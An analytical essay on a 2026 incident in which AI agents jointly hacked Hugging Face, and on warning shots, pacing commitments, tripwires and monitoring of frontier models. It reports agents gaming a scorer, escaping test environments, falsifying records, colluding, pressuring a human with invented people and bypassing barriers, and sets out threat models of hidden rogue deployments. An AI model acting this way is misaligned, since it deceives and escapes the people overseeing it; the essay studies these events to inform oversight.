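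Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* makes a better objection, that little about the hack was new. Earlier incidents support this. Models had already cheated and escaped from test environments, and the hackers who used Claude in 2025 had shown that AI could do most of the work of a break-in. The hack was new in that so many agents did these things together, for days, with nobody directing them.

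### More than halfway to a takeover?

The investigation made Ajeya Cotra much more pessimistic. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Soon after publication, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. That earlier cheating typically involved one agent editing a test to make it pass.

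Her six-month estimate was that leading agents would probably be *able* to set up a hidden and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. She clarified this after many readers took her to be predicting a takeover within that time. A takeover could follow if the deployment weakened the company's security, recruited newer models and gradually gained control of AI development, while governments and armies came to depend on the same systems.

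Her "50%" is a judgement, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. It is most persuasive about the agents' behaviour, which in six months had gone from small, solitary cheats to organised projects that outlasted individual agents, and much less persuasive as a count of the steps that remain. The July agents didn't try to keep themselves running, influence the training of later models or gain any hold over the people who ran the company. Their swarm collapsed when its runs ended, and it was still a long way from being able to survive a determined search.

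Cotra also made a stronger claim. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this might be the clearest warning shot people ever get, because the agents, which were hiding from the scorer, made almost no effort to hide from humans. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. But they did not alter their written reasoning, which openly described what they were doing.

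The agents apparently deceived whatever they thought could lower their scores. This supports Goertzel, but it also counts against Bostrom's critics, because it suggests that the July agents were open with people only because people weren't scoring them. If developers start to score agents on whether human reviewers approve of their work, the same habit could lead agents to deceive the reviewers.

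The warning also depended on a mistake by the agents. Agents with better judgement would have cheated more successfully and given people less to notice. If these agents had realised on the first night that the scorer wouldn't check their methods, they would have submitted the flags they had calculated and stopped. OpenAI would have seen some surprisingly good scores, and there would have been no incident at Hugging Face that weekend.

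Cotra expects later agents to interfere more with the systems that monitor them and to be less honest with people about it. She points out that a hidden rogue deployment could take a company's computing power and corrupt the training of later models without attacking anyone outside it, so the public might not hear of it. If the agents also falsified their records and stopped reasoning in English, investigators would have to ask another AI what had happened and would have no way to check its answer.

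By early December nobody had publicly reported a rogue deployment that lasted. This is only mildly reassuring. Cotra's six-month window has almost three months left, and her estimate is about what agents will be able to do, an ability they could gain without using it. A deployment that had stayed hidden would also not have been reported.

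## Would people recognise a warning and act on it?

OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a message board by late May, but the company didn't understand what this meant until July. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that the whole world would have this trouble with AI, because there is "no fire alarm" for AGI. He expected signs that AGI was close, but thought people could dispute each one, so none would make it common knowledge that it was time to act.

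Some people thought it was too early to work on AI safety and planned to start when AGI was nearer. Yudkowsky asked how they would know it was nearer, and how much time they would then have. He argued that if astronomers spotted alien ships that would reach Earth in thirty years, people would start planning at once. He also argued that anyone with a good reason to begin later would have a schedule of what to do and when, and he took the lack of one as a sign of procrastination.

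### The smoke-filled room

He based the argument on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students sat in a room filling in a questionnaire while smoke began to come through a vent. The results depended on who else was there:

| People in the room | How often a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students who knew nothing of the experiment | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
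| One student and two actors told to look unconcerned | 10% |

Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the psychologists' account of the students who sat with actors. Nine out of ten stayed the full six minutes, coughing, rubbing their eyes and waving the fumes away. They opened the window but didn't report the smoke.

Three people ought to be more likely than one to raise the alarm. If each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and paid no attention to the others, the chance that at least one would report it is

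1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 98%.

The real figure was 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is far too wide for chance to explain.

The usual explanation is that each student tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried. Everyone sees calm faces and concludes that there is probably no danger. Yudkowsky adds that people think they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really unsure what others will think of them. He points out that people find it much easier to leave when a fire alarm rings than when they see smoke coming under a door. Yet the alarm is weaker evidence of fire, since most alarms are false.

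Groups aren't always so passive. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a later study of video recordings of real public fights in several countries. Bystanders usually intervened, and somebody was more likely to help when more people were present. The results may differ because a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas smoke might be steam. If so, the smoke experiment is a good guide to how people would respond to AI only while the signs of danger are ambiguous.

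### Why experts are surprised

Yudkowsky thinks the signs will stay ambiguous, because even the people closest to an invention often can't tell that it is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

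People outside the leading project are in a worse position to judge how close an invention is, because its date depends on what the best-informed people know, and outsiders don't know as much. While Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago, a physicist elsewhere could still have thought that nuclear energy was decades away.

Researchers also tend to judge how hard a problem is by how hard it feels with today's tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier. But experts at the frontier work on whatever is still difficult, so their jobs never feel easy, and a researcher who waits for that feeling before worrying about AGI will wait too long.

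Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts came from any real model of progress. At one conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative replies. One was a robot putting away dishes without breaking them. The other was a program scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. Programs at the time scored 50–60%, and within months a new result came unexpectedly close to the score the panellist had named.

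Forecasts of human-level AI can vary widely depending on how the question is asked. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, which should mean almost the same thing, and their answer was 121 years. One reader suggested that the gap was partly because the second group had first given dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs, which may have led them to choose a later final date.

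These examples show that experts can be badly surprised, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky chose cases in which the invention came early, while other technologies, such as fusion power, have taken decades longer than expected. He grants that some people who said "fifty years" were right, but argues that being right felt no different from being wrong.

Yudkowsky's predictions about AI have only partly held up. He expected that even shortly before AGI arrived, people would find it barely acceptable to say it was ten years away, but in 2026 Demis Hassabis can say two to three years without embarrassment. Yudkowsky was right that experts would keep disagreeing, as they still dispute whether AGI is already here or decades away.

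### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who led the survey, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with the part about fire alarms. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) points out that real fire alarms often don't do what he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stay in the room even when an alarm rings. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for someone to tell them what to do. When a Woolworths shop caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant. Some customers there were reportedly unwilling to leave before finishing their meals or paying, though Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is.

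This is a problem for the idea that alarms work by creating common knowledge. If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, they can't infer from hearing one that everyone agrees it is time to go. Grace suggests that an alarm may help in a simpler way, by giving people evidence that doesn't depend on their own judgement. Someone who gets up because they think they smell smoke may look nervous, but if an alarm is ringing, they can point to it. A capability threshold could help for the same reason, because an engineer who wants to stop a training run could cite the company's own rule instead of defending a private fear.

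Grace argues more broadly that people usually escape dangers without any alarm. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk looking foolish by speaking up early, which makes it easier for others to follow. She tentatively accepts that people act less on a risk when others are watching, but expects this to slow the growth of concern across a whole society rather than stop it. She doesn't claim that the process is fast enough for AI, and thinks it looks fairly unhealthy.

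Embarrassment may also not be the main obstacle. Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that people who see others relaxed fail to interpret the smoke as dangerous. If researchers are privately worried but ashamed to say so, an anonymous survey would reveal it. But if their colleagues' calm has convinced them that nothing is wrong, the survey would find little worry, and somebody would have to change their minds with evidence.

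Both writers want people to act before the evidence is conclusive. Yudkowsky thinks people must either act on the signs available now or wait until it is too late. Grace thinks they can decide when to act as the evidence builds, provided they correct for a general tendency to be too nonchalant.

### MIRI's eight conditions

A warning shot might do what an alarm can't, by making the danger impossible to ignore. In 2026 MIRI proposed eight conditions that such an event would have to meet before it led to effective action:

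- **Likely.** The event has to happen at all.
- **Timely.** It comes while people can still prevent catastrophe.
- **Visceral.** It makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden.** It happens over a short enough time to be a single shared moment. Otherwise people get used to it gradually.
- **Unexpected.** It contradicts what people believed, so they have to think again.
- **Attributed to AI.** People believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
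- **Backlash.** It makes people hostile to further AI development, not keener on it.
- **Response ready.** Well-placed people already have a workable policy to propose.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding the list is. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, and the conditions were independent, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. The real chance would be somewhat higher because the conditions are related. A sudden event, for example, is more likely to be visceral. Several events would give more chances to meet all eight, but each event would also make the next less unexpected.

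MIRI graded some commonly discussed events on the first seven conditions. It left out the eighth, a ready response, because that depends mostly on what people did beforehand.

An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but proving that an AI had helped design the virus would be even harder than establishing the origin of COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about that origin, even though the pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. The company that ran the model might not have kept the conversation, or might prefer to hide it. A careful attacker could also divide the work among several models and accounts. Even if investigators proved AI's role, governments would want AI to help develop vaccines and watch for the next outbreak, so the disaster could speed up AI development. A severe pandemic might also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies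 kept building it.

A cyberattack on power, water or fuel would be easier to attribute to AI, and MIRI expects AI to play a part in the next one almost by default. The impression it made on people would depend on how much it disrupted their daily lives. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the pipeline's controls. The company stopped the pipeline anyway, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States.

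MIRI is more doubtful that a cyberattack would surprise anyone, because people have heard warnings about such attacks for years and get more used to them each time. It also expects much of the backlash to turn into demand for better AI defences. Anthropic made a similar argument after the 2025 spying campaign, saying that the abilities the attackers had used also made Claude crucial for defence. If a foreign government carried out a cyberattack, the public would probably blame that government and not AI.

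Military uses of AI are even less likely to provoke a backlash, because an army that sees AI win battles or save soldiers' lives will want more of it. MIRI concludes that a warning shot that leads to an adequate response may never come, and that nobody should wait for one.

### Hoping for a small disaster

Some people who worry about AI console themselves with the thought that a minor catastrophe will eventually convince everyone of the danger. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this is callous and mistaken. She argues that people working to prevent disasters shouldn't hope for one, and that a disaster wouldn't persuade people who weren't prepared to understand it.

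She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. The next such event would worry them less, because they would think they had heard it before.

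Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her. She knew enough about language and computing to have a clear idea of what a fluent machine would imply. When she saw one, she left her job in another field and started PauseAI US within months, while most other users carried on as before.

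In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give another reason why a clear warning may never come. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human didn't travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. The AIs that fail visibly will be weak, and people will draw conclusions about weak AIs. If terrorists tricked a model into helping them make a weapon, its developer could say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter model.

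COVID-19 has been cited as an example of a wasted warning. Biologists had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Nobody knows whether a leak caused the pandemic, but the possibility alone seemed reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, and most countries didn't. The September 11 attacks, by contrast, led to drastic action. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and they used the attacks to justify it, although Iraq had little to do with them. In both cases, the response depended more on what people had already prepared to do than on what the event showed.

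Elmore's critics accepted most of this but thought she had attacked a weak version of the idea. Political scientists have long studied "focusing events", which briefly make policymakers willing to consider things they would normally ignore. One can prepare for such moments without hoping for disasters. A campaigner who expects them would keep draft laws ready, build relationships with officials in advance, and avoid losing credibility by making alarming claims that few people will accept yet. Elmore agreed, but replied that nobody can use such a moment unless others have already spent years persuading people.

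Preparing a response in advance also protects people from their own later motives, as capability thresholds are meant to do. Once an AI has copied itself out of a company's computers, that company's lobbyists will have a say in the response. Using the invented numbers again, suppose an event has an 80% chance of meeting each of MIRI's first seven conditions. If there is a 40% chance that a response is ready, the event leads to action about 8% of the time. Raising the chance of readiness to 90% increases that to about 19%, and people can do this preparation before any disaster happens.

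### A letter that didn't ask for a pause

These theories had their first serious test in July 2026. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,171 signatories at one early count and 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

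The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to pause, and they didn't specify a date or level of AI ability at which anyone should. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter more broadly, as a call to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately described the request as one for tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary.

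This is less timid than it sounds, because governments that could already verify a slowdown could act much sooner after a warning. But the letter could speed up a future response only if governments built the verification tools, and it didn't commit anyone to using them.

It is also unclear how much the Hugging Face attack influenced the letter, which doesn't mention it. The reason the letter gives is that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could then advance faster than people can understand or control the results. It also explains that worried people hadn't slowed down because each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. That pressure is separate from the fear of embarrassment, since a chief executive who didn't mind looking foolish might still refuse to stop while competitors carried on.

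John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and one of the signatories, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Yudkowsky thought only a fire alarm could create this sort of common knowledge. The signatories helped create it themselves, much as Grace expected, by taking a public position together so that none of them had to do so alone.

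### OpenAI's pause

According to its chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI also had to pause its own training because of the incident, which he called the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was moving resources towards safety.

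The pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. By mid-August it had restarted some of that work, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones. He also said no single event had led to the pause. OpenAI's researchers had collected a series of observations showing different degrees of misalignment while abilities grew faster than expected. So even at the company whose agents carried out the attack, the decision to pause came partly from the slow accumulation of evidence that Grace describes.

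Some outsiders suspected that the pause was a marketing exercise, or a convenient explanation for training that was going badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell either from a real safety pause. But the company was losing money and falling behind Anthropic in revenue at the time, so a delay would have been an expensive way to get publicity.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September. It paused training again that month after another model escaped from a restricted environment on 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. By December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Whatever became of the largest run, the pauses delayed OpenAI's models without stopping their development, and the company could end them whenever it judged its safeguards good enough.

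### The companies agree to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued this because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and because of the Hugging Face attack. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have been catastrophic. He feared that within 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also told other companies to act as if the attack had happened to them.

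Amodei's reaction was unusual because he had said beforehand what would change his mind. He had written that much stronger action might be warranted one day, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write good rules. He described that evidence too vaguely for anyone to hold him to it, but he changed his position publicly when he thought it had arrived.

By pacing he meant giving companies time to align and safeguard each model, and letting outsiders confirm that they had. He did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps:

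1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

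He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, which is between 2% and 4% of that time.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. This came close to a fire alarm for the people who run those companies, because after that Saturday each of them could say that AI was moving too fast without looking foolish, and each knew that the others knew this.

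If embarrassment had been the main obstacle to acting on the warning, removing it should have led to much more action than it did. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing the companies to accelerate. Karpf (2026) argued more harshly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf observed that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale.

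Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* also questions the comparison with banking, where government supervisors work inside the banks. It points out that these supervisors have an effect because the state can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company has invited in can describe a problem but can't order anyone to fix it. Evaluators can still be useful, because a company that refused to act on a public report would have to explain itself to customers, staff and lawmakers, but the company would still make the final decision.

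By November, Amodei (2026) had moved towards supporting legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence favoured similar steps across the industry. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

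Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. How strongly people respond to a warning depends on whether they believe this. Someone who thinks careful companies can make the risk very small will ask for speed limits after an incident that someone who shares MIRI's view will see as a reason to stop.

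### How the Hugging Face incident scores

MIRI's conditions help to explain why the attack led to so much discussion and so few obligations. These grades are judgements, and the reasons matter more than the labels:

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Uncertain | On Amodei's estimate, far worse attacks could be possible between March and September 2027 |
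| Visceral | Fail for most people | It hurt nobody and interrupted no service that the public relies on |
| Sudden | Pass | OpenAI's admission gave people a single moment to react to |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | The scale of the cooperation surprised specialists, but models had cheated and escaped before |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI confirmed that its own agents did it |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Company leaders called for slower development, not for an end to it |
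| Response ready | Fail | A week later, the letter's signatories wrote that the tools for pacing AI didn't exist |

The timeliness grade depends on how fast institutions can respond. If governments needed 14 months to notice, agree and act, as in the earlier example, a response that began with OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 would finish in late September 2027, just after Amodei's range ends.

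Several grades also depend on the audience. The attack was visceral for Altman and a shock to Ajeya Cotra, but it was probably neither for someone who read that one technology company's software had broken into another's. The strongest reactions came from people inside the industry, who could picture what a more capable group of agents would have done. That fits Elmore's view that an event warns only those who already know what it would mean. It also suggests that MIRI's list is too strict if it requires every condition to hold for everyone, because an event that doesn't meet the conditions for the public can still change what a few powerful people do.

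People at AI companies who change their minds after a warning still face strong competitive pressure, and their new views don't bind rival companies. Without a broader backlash, lawmakers have less reason to act, so the companies mostly make new voluntary commitments.

### Attention and obligation

By early December, the attack had received a great deal of attention from people able to do something about it. Few of their responses forced anyone to behave differently:

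| Response | What it changed | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Made concern about speed respectable inside the industry | Nobody |
| OpenAI's pauses | Delayed some training | OpenAI, which could also end them |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Gave outsiders a view of its work | Anthropic |
| The September endorsements | Put the four biggest companies on record for a slower pace | Nobody |
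| Amodei's outline of a law | Gave lawmakers something to start from | Nobody, unless a legislature passes it |

In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government notice a danger sooner, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. At the end of November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

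The clearest prospect of enforcement is in Europe. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed break-ins by their agents. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

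The Commission can consider this because the EU passed the law before the attack, when nobody could know which companies it would affect first. The powers took effect only on 2 August, three weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face, and they may not cover the behaviour that caused the alarm. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the law covers dangerous products but not tests of the model that gave the warning, which wasn't yet for sale.

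## What monitoring would the warning period require?

A law that covered unreleased models would still depend on somebody examining them often enough. How often is enough depends on how fast the models improve. If an ability doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

Suppose an ability doubles every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates for time horizons. Inspectors test the best model every six months, and a response takes three months to have an effect. In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger level the day after a test. Nobody notices for six months and the response takes three more, so the ability grows for nine months, by 2^(9/4), or nearly fivefold. The trigger must therefore be set at about a fifth of the dangerous level.

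More frequent tests reduce this growth, but only down to a floor that the response time sets:

| Time between tests | Growth if the response takes 3 months | Growth if it takes 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 times | 91 times |
| 6 months | 4.8 times | 32 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 times | 19 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 13 times |
| Continuous testing | 1.7 times | 11 times |

A company that can act in three months gains a lot from testing monthly, because it can wait until a model is halfway to the dangerous level. A government that needs 14 months to act would have to start at about a thirteenth of that level, even with monthly tests. If AI became dangerous at a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and that government tested only twice a year, it would need a trigger at about 62 hours. The best public model, at about 40 hours, would reach that in under three months.

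These margins assume a steady pace of progress. On TasteVal, the test of research judgement, the leading models' efficiency used to double every 14 months and now doubles about every three. Over nine months, efficiency would increase to 1.6 times its starting level at the old pace and eight times at the new one. A trigger set in 2025 at 60% of the dangerous level would have left enough margin then, but far too little a year later.

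A low trigger is also hard to defend when it goes off, because officials would have to stop a profitable model that was, by their own account, only a fifth of the way to being dangerous. They are more likely to stop it if everyone has agreed beforehand that they should.

### Tripwires

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take particular precautions if a model has a particular ability. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In a second essay that year, he suggested some *tripwires*, abilities that could trigger such precautions. One is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a biological weapon. If a model has that ability, its developer must make sure users can't easily get such guidance from it. If the developer can't do this in time, it must delay the model.

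People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can make the same promise, because someone who expects no danger before 2060 doesn't expect to give anything up before then. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, considers this a strength of the approach. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

The promise is about an ability, which evaluators can only infer from test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. Such tests are slow. The trial with 153 novices took eight weeks of laboratory work, and an ability that doubled every four months would grow by more than a third in that time. Open Philanthropy has warned that evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

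The promise depends heavily on the good faith of the company that made it, because that company usually also decides whether a model has reached the tripwire, and it can rewrite the promise.

### How the companies' promises have worked

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is the best evidence that these promises can work. The company stopped some of its work on the model because it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability. Wording a tripwire this way is sensible when the tests are poor, because doubt then leads to more caution instead of more argument. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research has worked less well. People who had read the same assessment disagreed about whether the company had already crossed it.

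It also matters who inside a company makes the judgement. OpenAI had a Preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded this team at the end of July, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly divided the team's work among other teams, where senior staff took responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking. According to the newspaper, OpenAI called this streamlining before its stock-market listing.

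OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August, saying it had not disbanded the team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* says the company admitted only to one change of leader. The assessments evidently continued, since OpenAI published its finding on Astra about a week after the reported change. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone at the company still has the time and authority to hold a model back. A company that asks people to rely on its framework could settle such questions by publishing who makes each decision and announcing any changes.

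### Models that nobody outside can see

Tests for loss of control have to begin during training and continue while staff use the model, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such an unreleased model. Testing just before release is reasonable if the main worry is what customers will do with the model.

Monitoring also needs to cover training, because the July agents picked up some of their habit of working together during training. Someone who read the training transcripts at the time and knew why the behaviour mattered could have raised the alarm before July.

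The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reviewed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that earlier OpenAI models had met the same barrier in the test environment and given up. The barrier seemed sound because no model had tried hard enough to get through it. Engineers therefore need to retest their barriers with each new model, even if the barriers haven't changed.

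IST found that the incidents had three conditions in common: some safety filters were off, the agents had some route to the internet, and nobody was watching in real time. Testers sometimes have to turn filters off to get a meaningful test of hacking skill, and AISI had opened its internet connection on purpose, but testers can always monitor in real time.

Monitoring would have to be fast. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. Even if these were spread over the four and a half days that IST gives, the agents took one action every 22 seconds on average. No schedule of tests could keep up. Tests can show when agents become able to break into another company, but to stop a break-in, somebody has to watch the agents as they work.

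People can't read every transcript, so AI monitors have to read them first, and the monitors' mistakes add up. Anthropic's search for past incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them, and a person took ten minutes to check each flag, the checking would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of one person's work. A company can use a second, more expensive monitor to sort the flags. It can also let the monitor pause an agent until a person has checked the flag, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

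### Incidents and near misses

METR wants AI companies to log every case in which an agent clearly acts against its developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that outside researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR's study of internal agents at four companies had already documented 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments, made-up results and attempts by agents to cover their tracks.

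A log is most useful if it includes cases that did no harm. IST describes one at OpenAI, in which an internal model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its test environment so that it could post to the public code-sharing site GitHub instead. An engineer who saw only this case could repair the minor breach and forget it, but dozens of similar cases in a shared log would be a sign that models will work hard to get round a barrier for trivial reasons. OpenAI's staff had seen several such signs by late June, but nobody connected them.

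METR's investigators would ask what happened and then why. They would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, and check whether the developer's proposed repair would remove it. For this they would need to:

- run the models themselves in similar situations
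- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour
- retrain models without parts of that data, for the most thorough investigations, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this list, particularly on causes in training. As a result, the public knows a good deal about what the agents did but relies mainly on OpenAI's account of why they did it.

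METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months. During a three-month investigation, the ability of the leading models would grow by a factor of about 1.7, and the company might replace the model being investigated. METR therefore suggests publishing basic facts early, based on narrower inquiries. The slower search for causes is still worthwhile if companies train the next model in much the same way.

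IST's warning scale for comparing incidents runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (the means of controlling AI have fundamentally failed). An incident reaches level 2 when a warning behaviour moves from tests into real systems and several observations point to it. IST put the summer's incidents at level 2 because agents in each case had acquired resources without authorisation. It was most concerned about AISI's case, in which an agent invented people to pressure a human.

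A shared scale makes it harder for one company to call a "glitch" what another would call a break-in. IST published its rating on 6 August, before outside investigators had described how the Hugging Face agents recruited one another, and a good scale should allow ratings to be revised when such evidence appears. But IST's levels don't commit anyone to a response. They would work as tripwires only if companies and governments had agreed what to do at level 2 before reaching it. The levels also depend on what people have discovered, so a rogue deployment that escaped detection could leave the official level at 0.

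### Access by permission and by law

Nearly all outside access to these models so far has been voluntary. This has advantages, because voluntary access can begin without a law and companies may show trusted outsiders more than they would show a regulator who can fine them. METR learned of its 44 incidents through voluntary access.

The drawback of voluntary access is that the company sets the terms. It can redact findings, refuse to let investigators run a model, or stop inviting them if it dislikes what they write. Voluntary access can also make open companies look worse than secretive ones, because a company that had kept METR out would have added no incidents to the count, however badly its agents behaved.

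The White House accord of 29 September 2026 made the voluntary approach more formal. Its six signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by their boards. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The administration was considering giving the accord legal force. Without legal force, a company that fails an audit mainly risks damage to its reputation.

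Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). According to The Rundown AI, an AI newsletter, he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce commitments that are now voluntary. But in the essay he didn't give a numerical threshold for a pause or say how long one should last.

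The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission some of these powers, at least over models on sale, which it can use without an invitation. The Act, as passed in 2024, also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission soon after it knows that a model will exceed that threshold. Developers can predict this before training starts, so the Commission can receive the notice before the model exists.

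The Act also requires developers of such models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but this works only if they are also required to monitor for them. The reporting rule would have done little in July, because OpenAI couldn't have reported an attack it didn't know was happening.

### The case against heavy monitoring

Some critics think strict monitoring would be premature because regulators would have to base rules on measures that keep failing. Time-horizon tests ran out of long enough tasks within a year or so, and company thresholds describe what one model can do, whereas the July agents were dangerous largely as a group. A law that fixed the wrong measure could lead companies to focus their safety work on passing an obsolete test. It would also burden small developers more than large ones, which can afford staff to deal with inspectors.

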